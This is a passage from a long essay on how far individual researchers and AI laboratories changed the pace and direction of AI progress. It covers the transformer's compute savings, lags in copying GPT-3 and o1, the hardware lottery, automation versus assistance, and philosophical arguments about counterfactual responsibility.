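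Both sides of the argument about inevitability can cite these results. A very small number of ideas accounted for most of the gains, which suggests that the few people behind them mattered a great deal. But the ideas helped so much only because compute had become plentiful. The fitted curves for the transformer and the LSTM cross at roughly 10¹³ operations, perhaps a day of computing on a late-1990s desktop, and the LSTM does better below that point. The curves are unreliable so far outside the range of the experiments, but someone who built a transformer in 1997 would probably have seen little reason to persist with it.

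A single idea can also look like steady progress by many people. Suppose developers train larger and larger transformers of the same design, without any new ideas. Their methods would seem to improve by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes a related criticism of three published estimates of how long it takes for the compute needed for a given result to halve. The estimates are close, at 8, 6 and 7½ months, but they measure different things.

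### From compute to years

The compute used to train notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year. A change that cuts the compute needed by a factor of g is therefore equivalent to ln g / ln 4.1 years of growth in compute budgets, which is a rough estimate of how much earlier it brought progress.

| Change | Saving in compute | Equivalent growth in budgets |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, at 2017 budgets | 77 times | 3.1 years |
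| LSTM to early transformer, at 2023 budgets | 352 times | 4.2 years |
| Rebalancing size and text, at 2023 budgets | 3.7 times | 11 months |
| A typical small improvement | Under 1.5 times | Under 4 months |

On these figures, an LSTM trained on a 2023 budget would have performed about as well as an early transformer trained on a 2019 budget, so the delay would have been about four years if nobody had ever found a replacement for the LSTM. If somebody else had proposed the transformer in 2019 instead of 2017, the delay would have been closer to two years, because developers could have used the new design with all the compute they had by then. A contribution therefore brings progress forward by roughly the time somebody else would have taken to make it or the time budgets would have taken to grow enough to match its benefit, whichever is shorter.

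For most improvements, it therefore hardly matters whether the next discoverer was one year behind or ten. Even if nobody else would ever have found a trick that saves a third of the compute, a few months of growth in budgets would have made up for its absence. The delay makes much difference only for something as large as the transformer.

The conversion assumes that budgets would have grown at the same rate, which is doubtful. Companies spent more on language models because larger ones kept getting better. If LSTMs had improved more slowly, investors would probably have invested less, and the delay without any replacement could have been well over four years.

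### Better text

Much of the remaining progress may have come from better training text rather than better models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data could account for most of the improvement people usually credit to algorithms.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tests this directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took one publicly documented way of building a model and one public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Their series starts two years after the transformer was introduced, so the small gain from models agrees with what Gundlach and colleagues found for later changes.

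The savings overlap here too. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44, but Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years.

The people who improved the training text were probably quite replaceable. Most of the collections are selections from the same public archive of web pages, and a team can test a new filter by training small models and comparing the results. Several groups were doing this in any given year, and not every attempt helped. In these tests, the Pile, which includes scientific papers, patents and legal opinions, did worse than the competing 2019 collection.

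Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant. Much of it stopped large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory, which doesn't help a small model that would have trained successfully anyway. They also suspect that filtering data carefully matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text. Both effects would make their experiments on small models overstate the importance of data.

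### Without the transformer

Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer in June 2017. Its main component is attention, which lets the model relate each word directly to the other words in a passage. An LSTM has to keep any useful information in a running summary, and it tends to lose some of it.

In 2021, AI forecasters argued online about what would have happened if nobody had proposed the transformer. One side thought it was clear that language models would have stayed on a plateau for a long time. They said hardly anybody had trained an LSTM language model with more than about 100 million parameters, because beyond that size LSTMs gained little from more compute, and no better LSTM had appeared since the transformer was introduced. In their view, OpenAI would have spent $10 million on an LSTM version of GPT-3, been disappointed by the results and given up.

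Their opponents replied that the performance of LSTMs can't show what would have happened without the transformer. That depends on what the many people who took up transformers after 2017 would have worked on instead. Once the transformer existed, there was much less reason to improve its rivals, so the lack of a better LSTM is weak evidence that none was possible.

How long AI progress would have been delayed without the transformer depends on which earlier developments are also assumed missing. Researchers had been adding attention to LSTMs since 2014, and the transformer is roughly what remains when the LSTM is taken out. The delay might have been long if attention had never been invented, but if attention was already popular and the only missing step was dropping the LSTM, it is less likely that many years would have passed before someone tried it.

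Even the size of the 2017 advance was in dispute. The original paper tested the transformer on translation, and its results imply anything from no reduction in compute to a more than 300-fold reduction, depending on which languages and earlier systems one compares.

Work by other groups suggests that some alternative to the LSTM would have arrived fairly soon without the transformer paper. In May 2017, a month before that paper, researchers at Facebook published a translation system that used attention and convolutions, which combine neighbouring words through a sliding window, instead of an LSTM. It ran much faster than the LSTM systems of the time. Other researchers had already applied attention between the words of a single sentence. All these groups had a strong incentive to find a design that suited parallel chips, but it is less clear that they would have found one that improved with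 compute as well as the transformer does.

*You Could've Invented Transformers* outlines how a student might work out the transformer's design in stages. The first stage is counting which words follow which, followed by neural networks that represent similar words by similar numbers, and then convolutions that cover more and more of the passage. The student can then ask why the weights that mix the words should be fixed, and get nearly to a transformer by computing from the words themselves how much each should take from every other.

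The essay's account makes the transformer look less like a stroke of genius, but it is weak evidence about lead time. According to the essay, its history is imaginary, and the real discovery took a huge amount of trial and error. Even in the imagined version, the step from convolutions to attention is the trickiest and isn't obvious. That version also includes MLP-Mixer, a design that researchers published in 2021, when they already knew from transformers what to look for.

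The timing of a contribution also mattered. In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed fast weight programmers, networks that change some of their own connections as they process input. Computers were far too slow at the time for anyone to demonstrate the idea's value, and few people took it up. Researchers later recognised that these networks were closely related to a simplified form of attention.

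Scaling laws, too, might have been discovered without the transformer. In December 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu showed that the error of LSTM language models falls along a smooth curve as the training data grows. Somebody could have scaled up LSTMs because of this result, found the gains too expensive and looked for a better design.

A delay of one to three years seems more likely than no delay or a plateau lasting decades. This judgement is based on how close other groups were, and nobody has measured the delay.

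### GPT-3 and its followers

GPT-3 was a much larger version of an existing design, so how far it brought AI forward depends on how soon somebody else would have thought such a model worth the money. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* traces how other groups came to have similar models after OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020.

Seven months after GPT-3 came out, DeepMind had a better language model, Gopher. Outsiders waited 23 months for a model as good as GPT-3 that they could download. Meta, which had set out to copy GPT-3, then released OPT-175B to researchers who applied for it. EleutherAI, an independent group of researchers, had also tried to copy GPT-3 but had not succeeded by late 2022.

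These lags depend on which dates one uses. DeepMind didn't publish Gopher until December 2021, which put it 19 months behind OpenAI by publication date. OpenAI also seems to have held back GPT-3's paper for about four months. DeepMind was probably closer to a year behind than seven months if one counts from when each model existed.

DeepMind and Google already had the computers, engineers and data to build a model like GPT-3, but they didn't know how useful it would be or how predictably models improved with size. GPT-3 showed them both. Across all the cases it studied, Rethink Priorities ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most helped other developers build similar models, ahead of donated compute and free software.

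Most other groups were short of compute and, to a lesser extent, experienced people. Rethink Priorities estimates that the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B, a difference due mainly to better chips. With about $10 million for the whole project, a group would have needed roughly four people with two years' full-time experience of training large models between them. With $2 million, it would have needed skills and equipment that only the top three to seven laboratories had. The 23-month gap therefore reflects a shortage of money more than GPT-3's originality.

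Rethink Priorities also guesses that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and the scaling laws, somebody else would have discovered one or the other about six months later. Its 90% interval for this delay is 1 to 18 months.

The guess of six months may be too short for the model itself, because it covers whichever discovery came first. A group that had found only the scaling laws would still have had to raise the money and train a model. DeepMind took at least seven months even after it had read about the finished model. The guess is therefore compatible with a lead of a year or more for a model like GPT-3.

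### Shorter lags since GPT-3

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and the first version of o1 in September 2024. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to train o1 to work through a problem at length before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and that did about as well as o1 on mathematics and programming.

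| OpenAI model | Lag until a rival had a comparable model | Lag until an open model was comparable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 7 months (DeepMind's Gopher) | 23 months (Meta's OPT-175B) |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 9 months (Google's Gemini Ultra) | 16 months (Meta's Llama 3.1) |
| o1, September 2024 | 4 months (DeepSeek's R1) | 4 months (DeepSeek's R1) |

Three models from one company are a small sample, and "comparable" rests largely on the developers' own test results. Counting from release dates also understates how far behind the followers were. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022, seven months before releasing it, so Google was about 16 months behind. Even so, the lag for open models has clearly shortened across these three cases.

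OpenAI kept the details of o1's method secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users, but it announced that it had used reinforcement learning, and that results kept improving with more of it and with more time to think. A rival that had been dividing its efforts among five approaches could now put everything into one. Even if rivals then matched o1 quickly, that wouldn't show that OpenAI had become more replaceable.

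In February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek had already published a paper on using reinforcement learning to improve a model's mathematics, with an algorithm that it later used for R1. It might have built a reasoning model in 2025 even without o1. We can't tell from the release dates whether OpenAI's true lead was shorter than the four months between o1 and R1 or much longer.

The case also shows that the size of an advance is a poor guide to how much sooner its developer made it happen. One estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite equates the gain from reasoning models to using about ten times as much compute in basic training, although the models cost more to run. Compute budgets take about 20 months to grow that much. If DeepSeek would have developed reasoning models by the middle of 2025 without any help, OpenAI brought them forward by less than half that time.

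Followers can sometimes borrow from the leader's model as well as its ideas. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the output of another, usually larger, one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the fall in the cost of running a model at a given level of ability to distillation. A company that distils a competitor's model can catch up quickly but still be unable to make the next advance alone.

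### Telling a short lead from a quick copy

The best evidence would be dated records of what rivals were doing before an announcement, such as plans, budgets and logs of training runs. If DeepMind had set aside the compute for a model of Gopher's size before OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, OpenAI's lead was short, but if DeepMind approved the project in June, the lead could have been years. These records probably still exist, but companies have little reason to release them.

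Other groups can't learn from a result while it is unpublished, so what they find in that time is evidence of how far behind they were. DeepMind held Gopher back for about nine months longer than it needed to, but Gopher is a poor test because everyone had already seen GPT-3. A much better test would be a new method that a laboratory kept secret for a year, provided that the laboratory later said when it had found it.

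Laboratories could also set up a confidential archive like the Protein Data Bank. Each would deposit a sealed, dated description of every important result, to be opened two or three years later. Historians could then count how often two laboratories had reached the same result before either announced it, and how many months apart. They would also count the discoveries that only one laboratory made. Employees who change jobs would complicate the count, since they can carry an unpublished idea to a competitor.

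Until such records exist, the most practical test is probably to compare how quickly rivals catch up after different kinds of announcement. A laboratory may reveal only that something works, as OpenAI mostly did with o1, or it may publish the method, sometimes along with the model, as DeepSeek did with R1. If rivals catch up almost as quickly after a bare result as after a full description, they probably lacked the confidence to try rather than the technique. The comparison would have to be between advances of similar difficulty, though, and laboratories are likely to be most secretive about the ones they think are hardest to copy.

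## Whether single contributions have set the direction of AI

OpenAI may have brought large language models forward by a year or so. Even a lead that short could change the direction of AI if everyone else then committed to what the leader had built. The most likely sources of lasting influence are the fit between transformers and graphics chips, the aims of the people who founded the leading laboratories, and the present choice between AI that replaces workers and AI that assists them. How much each one matters depends on whether AI would have developed the same way without it.

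### The hardware lottery

Engineers designed graphics chips, or GPUs, for video games, which need huge numbers of independent multiplications. Training a neural network takes much the same arithmetic, and from 2006 Nvidia's CUDA software let people use the company's GPUs for calculations unrelated to graphics. *Convergence* (2026), an essay on why AI systems around the world have become so alike, argues that researchers then settled on the designs that made the best use of these chips. The transformer prevailed because it handles word order by multiplying large grids of numbers.

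In *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had developed the main techniques by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow to show what the networks could do, and most of the field worked on other things for two more decades. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

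Neural networks were held back for a long time by a lack of suitable hardware, then succeeded on GPUs, which nobody had designed for them. This suggests that the lack of hardware delayed neural networks but did not permanently change the direction of AI. Several groups tried training networks on GPUs between 2006 and 2012, which also suggests that no single person was essential to combining the two.

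The transformer may be harder to displace because companies now design chips and software specifically for it. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which a design that runs fast on existing chips attracts more experiments, better software and more investment, which improve the design further. This loop is similar to Arthur's model of competing technologies.

### What it costs to try a different design

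Hooker cites the capsule network, which tracks how the parts of an object fit together, as one example of a design that suffered. It ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on chips tuned to multiply large grids of numbers. Hooker estimated that developing a new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years.

Suppose a new design needs 40% less arithmetic than a transformer, but existing chips run it at half their usual speed (these figures are invented). Training it would then cost a laboratory 20% more (0.6 × 2 = 1.2). A chip that ran the design at full speed and cost $80 million to develop would pay for itself once the laboratory had replaced $200 million of spending on transformers. Several companies spend far more than that on computing every year, so the cost of developing the chip can't be the main obstacle, even if it is now ten times higher.

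It is harder to find out whether the 40% saving is real. A small trial may not show how the design behaves at large scale, and a large trial costs more than using a transformer. The company also has to believe that the advantage will still exist in three years, after thousands of other people have improved the transformer.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that chips built for transformers could lead people to neglect text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and repeatedly refines it instead of writing one word at a time. Text diffusion is a poor example of an approach shut out by hardware, because most text diffusion models are themselves transformers and run on the same chips.

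Image generation is better evidence on the other side, because its leading method has changed more than once. Generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another tries to spot the fakes, gave way to diffusion, and many diffusion systems now use transformers. According to *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026), chipmakers adapted to these changes after they happened, because chips take two or three years to develop and model designs change faster. It concludes that hardware did not guide the designs at all, which goes too far. All the successful methods ran well on GPUs, and a history of successful methods leaves out any that people abandoned because they ran badly. But the history does show that model designs can change a great deal while the kind of chip stays the same.

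Researchers can also influence which chips manufacturers build. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises researchers to write methods for hardware that isn't yet widely available, since this gives manufacturers a reason to build it. Software may also become a smaller obstacle to using new chips. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, describes AI agents that plan, write and test programs over many steps. If they can also rewrite AI software for unfamiliar chips, trying a different design will become easier.

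### Whether research has narrowed

If the transformer had fixed the direction of AI, researchers should have stopped working on other approaches, and in language processing many did. *Citations Are Late* (2026), which covers 39,116 papers from 2013 to 2022, reports that the share of papers on recurrent models (the family that includes the LSTM) fell from 43% in 2016 to 7% in 2022. The transformer's share rose from zero to 47%.

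The design then spread to other fields. *Demystifying the Evolution of Neural Networks with BOM Analysis* (2025) looked at which network components programmers reused across 55,997 software projects. Transformers for computer vision rose from 8% of this reuse in 2020 to 20% in 2023.

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counts papers at five leading AI conferences. The number with "language model" among their keywords grew more than tenfold in three years, but the paper totals show that much other work continued.

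| Year | All papers | Language-model papers | Share | Other papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8,733 | Under 340 | Under 4% | About 8,400 |
| 2023 | 12,121 | 944 | 8% | 11,177 |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 3,720 | 19% | 16,080 |

The number of other papers nearly doubled. Some of these were also on a newly fashionable subject, diffusion models, which rose from about 128 papers to 2,101 over the same three years. Work on reinforcement learning grew steadily. The keyword count probably exaggerates the change a little, because researchers who once named a particular task, such as translation, may now describe the same work as a study of language models.

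Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, measured how much pairs of papers differ in their words and technical terms, using 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The average difference hardly changed in physics and mathematics, but in computer science it fell at an almost constant rate. The fall began before the transformer appeared in 2017, so neither the transformer nor ChatGPT can have started it, and it slowed slightly after 2021. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the fall to the field's concentration on deep learning (neural networks with many layers) and later on generative AI.

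Part of the fall may be due to computer science papers becoming more standardised. The share following a common five-part outline rose from 25% to 55%. Biomedical papers also seemed to become more alike, but this was largely because journals had added standard passages about licences and authors' contributions.

A field can also become more uniform because one part of it grows. If AI made up 20% of computer science papers, two papers picked at random would both be about AI 4% of the time. If its share grew to 60%, that would happen 36% of the time, even if AI research were as varied as before. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) looked at AI separately and found that its diversity had stagnated rather than steadily fallen. It also found that research involving companies was less diverse than university research but more influential. Researchers have clearly moved towards neural networks,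 but they may not all be moving towards one design.

### Rivals that became parts

Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, examined 59 releases from 14 model families, up to September 2026. They found that the attention designs in published models had recently become more varied, and that developers were increasingly combining different kinds in one model.

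The main reason is the computation and memory that attention requires. In a standard transformer, attention compares each word with every earlier one. A passage of 1,000 words needs about 500,000 comparisons, and one a hundred times as long needs about 5 billion, or ten thousand times as many. The model also has to store a record of every earlier word. Two newer components, linear attention and state space models, instead keep a summary of fixed size. In this they resemble the LSTM, but developers can train them in parallel on GPUs. As *Priming* (2026) explains, standard attention retains each earlier word exactly, but needs more computation and memory as the text gets longer. A fixed-size summary can lose details, such as a telephone number given several pages earlier.

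Hybrid models use both linear and standard attention. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that in these models, linear attention helps work out what to look for and standard attention looks it up. Tan and colleagues also compared 11 high-performing models with published weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) and found that direct lookup of earlier words had a persistent role. They chose the models by hand, and some developers don't disclose their designs, so the comparison can't show how much of the AI in use is hybrid.

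Instead of training a hybrid from scratch, developers can also convert a trained transformer into one by replacing standard attention in some of its layers and training it further to recover its abilities. *Priming* and *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) both take this approach. Choosing the layers is difficult, since a 32-layer model that keeps standard attention in eight of them allows about 10.5 million combinations. Conversion avoids much of the work of switching designs, just as fitting new keys to an old typewriter avoided replacing the machine. But it helps only designs that can reuse most of a transformer, so a design that shares nothing with one would still have to be trained from scratch.

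The transformer doesn't look as permanent a choice as a railway gauge. In 2017, several groups were looking for a design that suited parallel chips, and people are now replacing attention, the transformer's most distinctive part, where it needs too much computation. The wider commitment to very large networks and fast matrix multiplication looks much harder to reverse, but no single paper or company was responsible for it.

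### A world without the AI laboratories

DeepMind's founders set out in 2010 to build general AI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. OpenAI's founders had the same aim in 2015, and former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021. Many of these people also worried that such AI would be dangerous.

One thought experiment removes all three companies, along with the writers who had drawn attention to the danger. Researchers still invent the transformer, because they still want better machine translation and a way to use parallel chips. Cloud computing companies sell language models as office software, and nobody calls them a step towards general AI, so nobody spends much on making them larger until the mid-2020s. By the time companies discover that larger models work better, chips have improved a lot, so progress is late but unusually fast. Companies treat each failure as a fault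 to patch, and hardly anyone studies what could happen if the systems became more capable than people.

Critics of this scenario think the world of 2025 would have looked much the same without these people, only six months to a year behind and with less work on safety. The idea of thinking machines was already familiar from philosophy courses, science fiction and the publicity around Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Engineers whose chatbots improved would have wanted to keep improving them. A defender can answer that useful technologies sometimes go undeveloped for a long time, and that laboratories whose founders cared about safety still behave differently from others.

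The scenario isn't evidence for either side, since its events are invented. It also removes several companies and an intellectual movement at once, so even if it were right, it wouldn't show that any one founder mattered. But the disagreement depends on whether Google or Microsoft would have paid for a very large language model without OpenAI's example, which historians could investigate. Google and DeepMind had the means to build something like GPT-3 but hadn't, which gives the scenario some support. On the other hand, Baidu had already published evidence in 2017 that language models improve predictably with more data.

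Drago makes a stronger claim for the founders. He points out that donors promised OpenAI a billion dollars without expecting a return, that Google gave away the transformer by publishing it, and that most people at OpenAI didn't expect ChatGPT to succeed. He thinks these decisions brought general AI decades closer, and notes that experts now expect it much sooner than they did in 2020. The change in forecasts is weak support, because experts may have overestimated the problem's difficulty in 2020. OpenAI also received only about $130 million in donations before it turned to investors. The evidence on the transformer and GPT-3 suggests a gain of a few years at most.

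Training on human preferences is probably the clearest case in which safety concerns changed the technology itself. In 2017 a group from OpenAI and DeepMind that included several safety researchers showed how to train a system by asking people which of two results they preferred. OpenAI later used the method for ChatGPT, and its competitors adopted it too. Without the safety researchers' work, companies might have considered the method too expensive and sold cruder models. They would probably still have had models that followed instructions, because in 2021 researchers at Google trained a language model to do so using many tasks written as instructions, without asking anyone to compare answers. It is more doubtful that companies would have learned to collect people's preferences as early.

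### Practices that one laboratory started

Laboratories also copy one another's rules and habits. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy stating what precautions it would take if its models developed particular dangerous abilities. OpenAI published a similar policy that December, and Google DeepMind did so the following May. Imitation seems to have been only one of the reasons. A non-profit organisation now called METR had helped develop the idea, and the British government had asked companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish policies of this kind. Without Anthropic, governments would probably still have persuaded companies to publish some kind of safety policy, perhaps with less emphasis on testing for particular abilities.

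Meta seems to have influenced what other AI developers built more than whether anyone released model weights at all. Although people often credit Meta with making such releases normal, Google released the weights of its language model BERT in 2018, and EleutherAI had released several models by 2022. Meta's Llama models, which appeared from 2023, were much more capable and gave other developers a design to copy. The Chinese company 01.AI, for example, based its first large model on Llama's design.

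Technical conventions spread fastest. According to *Convergence*, other companies copied the chat window that OpenAI introduced with ChatGPT, along with the message format behind it. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI agents to use outside programs such as calendars and databases. Within six months nearly every major model provider supported it.

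*Convergence* doubts that such conventions reveal much influence, because the protocol only packages something developers already needed. That is probably right about what the protocol does, but many formats could have done the same job, and every company that now connects a program to an AI agent has a reason to use the one others use. Anthropic may have determined a lasting detail of something that was going to exist anyway, as Stephenson did with his railway gauge. Such details can matter, since a protocol affects how easily a user can see and limit what an agent does.

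### Replacing workers or assisting them

Laboratories are still deciding how much to focus on AI that does whole jobs and how much on AI that helps people do them. Barnett and colleagues think this choice is only about timing. They give the example of a company that cleans rooms. If it gives its cleaners better tools, it still needs a person in every room. If it builds a robot that does the entire job, it can make a thousand of them and clean a thousand rooms at once.

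Some invented prices show why the outcome might change over time. A cleaner earns $20 an hour and cleans one room an hour. A tool that costs $4 an hour doubles the cleaner's speed, so each room costs $12, which is cheaper than a robot that costs $30 a room. If the robot's cost falls to $1 a room, a cleaner with a $4 tool would have to clean 24 rooms an hour to compete, and the tool would then be doing almost all the work.

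This argument is strong for jobs in which the customer cares only about the result. It is weaker where the person contributes something the AI lacks, such as knowledge nobody has written down, or where the customer wants a person to be responsible. In chess, a strong player with a computer could beat a computer alone for some years after Deep Blue's victory. People now add very little to the best programs, though audiences still prefer to watch people play.

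Drago accepts that full automation is possible but thinks AI that assists workers could remain competitive for a long time. He expects people who fear losing their jobs to pay for tools that keep them employable, and says they outnumber the companies trying to automate work. More customers would mean more feedback and faster improvement, as happened with solar panels. He also thinks talented researchers can choose which kind of AI gets built, because there are so few of them. His company makes AI for individual users, so he has a commercial interest in this view, as Barnett and colleagues have in theirs.

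Drago argues that workers can buy tools only while they have wages, so if automation removes enough jobs first, the market for assistive AI will shrink and its developers will fall behind for good. Whether automation or assistance improves first would then determine which one people end up with, and developing assistive AI a few years sooner could have a permanent effect.

Acemoglu also thinks the direction is open, though he puts more weight on policy. In 2023 he, David Autor and Simon Johnson proposed taxing employment at the same rate as the ownership of equipment and software, because American taxes favour equipment and software over workers. On his theory, equal rates would change which inventions are profitable for companies. They wouldn't necessarily keep people employed if machines became far cheaper than workers at everything.

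Political resistance could change the outcome too. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises forecasts in which people gradually lose control to AI and hardly anyone objects. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of a technology to a door, which people must open and then decide to walk through. Barnett and colleagues' warning about falling behind is a good answer to such resistance only if replacing people has a large advantage over assisting them, and nobody has measured that advantage for most jobs.

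Both sides expect AI assistants to be more popular than full automation while AI can't do whole jobs reliably, so their popularity today doesn't help settle the matter. The decisive cases will be occupations where AI alone can do the whole job as well as a person with AI tools, and where no law requires a person. Suppose some governments subsidise assistance in those occupations for ten years and then stop, while others never do. If employers everywhere have fully automated those jobs five years after the subsidies end, Barnett and colleagues are right about where competition leads. If employers in the subsidised countries still prefer assisted workers, at the same taxes and without special protection, then policy has changed the direction of the technology.

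An earlier sign would be the difference in performance between an AI alone and a person working with it. Researchers could measure this in law, medicine and programming each time a better model appears. If the person's contribution keeps shrinking towards nothing, as it did in chess, the case that AI will inevitably replace people becomes much stronger. If better models make the person more valuable, or if the result depends on whether the developer designed the system for joint work, developers have a real choice about whether AI replaces people.

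## What an AI researcher or laboratory can expect to change

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, told the *New York Times* that he had left Google and that part of him regretted his life's work. He said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. Barnett and colleagues use the same argument to recruit people to build AI that replaces workers. In a passage Drago quotes, they write that the only real choice is whether to hasten this revolution or wait for others to start it.

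Hinton was probably right that someone else would eventually have done his work, since several groups were already training neural networks on graphics chips before his students' success in 2012. But his work could still have made a difference, because a replacement may come years later, do only part of the work, or do it differently.

In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job in a laboratory that develops them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal, so the work will go more slowly if George accepts. The fact that someone else would otherwise do the work becomes a reason to take the job, and some people who worry about AI give a similar reason for working at a leading laboratory. The argument is convenient for anyone who wants the job anyway.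 It also assumes that George could keep working slowly without his employer noticing.

### Responsibility without making a difference

Jonathan Glover, another philosopher, examined the excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He distinguished it from the similar excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, 100 bandits each steal a different villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next time, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so every bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover answers that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm to each of 100 people, which adds up to one lunch.

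That answer doesn't cover a bandit whom someone else would replace. If a 101st bandit is waiting to take the same beans, the villagers lose the same amount whether or not the hundredth comes. Glover judged acts mainly by their consequences, so he accepted that the direct effect could be zero and looked at side effects, such as the example a refusal sets.

Other philosophers deny that responsibility depends on making a difference. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither gunman changed the outcome, but few people would say that neither was responsible for his death. On this view, Hinton's excuse fails even if someone else would have done the same work. Refusing may still do no good, though, so a researcher who wants to reduce a danger has to ask what would happen after she left.

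In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says he sees no technical obstacles to much more powerful AI, as long as it gets the resources it needs, but still feels "a lot of responsibility" for his own role and his company's.

### If a laboratory closed

Suppose a laboratory that makes 10% of all progress in the most capable AI models closes. If other laboratories make up 80% of what it would have done, progress slows by 10% × 20%, or 2%. Over five years, the field loses 2% of 60 months, or 1.2 months. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that laboratories' contributions can be added together.

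| Share of the lost work that others replace | Change in the pace of progress | Effect over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −10% | 6 months lost |
| 50% | −5% | 3 months lost |
| 80% | −2% | 1.2 months lost |
| 95% | −0.5% | 9 days lost |
| 100% | None | None |
| 120% | +2% | 1.2 months gained |

The last row could happen if the staff and money moved to a competitor that used them better. The rate could also be below zero if the laboratory had been making its rivals hurry. If they did 5% less work once it had gone, the field would lose 4.5 percentage points on top of the laboratory's own 10, a total loss of 8.7 months over five years.

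The loss also depends on when others replace the laboratory's contribution. If nobody replaces it in the first year and others replace all of it from then on, the loss after five years is again 1.2 months. After ten years it is still 1.2 months, whereas a constant replacement rate of 80% would lead to a loss of 2.4 months.

Rivals may also replace some parts of a laboratory's work more readily than others. Suppose that the same laboratory did 30% of all research on making AI safe, and that its rivals would replace 80% of its work on capabilities but only 20% of its work on safety. Closing it would slow capabilities by 2% and cut safety research by 24%. In that case, a laboratory that cared only about safety should stay open. But if its presence also made rivals hurry, it would have to weigh the loss of safety research against those 8.7 months.

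A single employee has a tiny effect on the pace of progress. If a laboratory of 500 equally productive researchers does a tenth of the field's work, each researcher does 0.02% of it. If one leaves and her successor is 90% as productive, the field loses 0.002% of its output, or about 53 minutes of progress over five years. If she were 20 times as productive as the average researcher, and her successor were still 90% as productive as her, the loss would be about 18 hours.

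Even 53 minutes can matter if enough lives are at risk. If an extra year of preparation lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, 53 minutes would lower it by about one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving about 8,000 lives. But about 60 million people die each year, and if advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, its arriving 53 minutes later would mean about 3,000 more deaths. Other guesses would reverse the comparison, so the researcher's decision depends much more on whether faster progress is good than on how small her share of it is.

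### Effects that add up to more than the whole

Suppose two people found a company worth $100 million that neither could have founded alone. Each has a counterfactual effect of $100 million, because the company would not exist if either were missing. Both figures are correct, but adding them would be a mistake, since the total of $200 million is twice what the company is worth. Similarly, if a project worth $100 million needed contributions from two donors, and each gave $80 million because the whole result depended on it, together they would spend $160 million, more than the project is worth.

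The effects of individual laboratories can also add up to less than their combined effect. If two laboratories make the same discovery in the same week, the world would still have had it if one had been absent. Each laboratory therefore has almost no effect individually, even though there would have been no discovery if both had been absent.

Economists sometimes divide credit with the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. If a $100 million company needs both of its founders, the first to join adds nothing and the second adds $100 million, so each gets $50 million on average. If two laboratories would each have made the same discovery alone, the first adds everything and the second adds nothing, so each again gets half. This seems a fair way to share praise or blame, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to leave. It gives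 equal shares in both cases, even though losing a founder would destroy the company and the world would be almost the same if one of the laboratories had never started.

People who act together can have a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. A laboratory can replace one departing researcher within a few months, but if 200 left in the same week, it would probably struggle to find comparable replacements. That gives employees a reason to coordinate even when each is easy to replace.

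### Training from human feedback

People who set out to steer a technology may also speed it up. The example people in AI argue about most is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training models on human preferences that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, one of the safety researchers who developed RLHF, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023), two months after ChatGPT came out.

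Christiano still thought the work had been worth doing. He argued that the simplest plausible ways to make AI do what people want depend on this kind of training, and that somebody had to get the basic version working before anyone could study its harder problems, such as what to do when people can't tell whether an answer is good.

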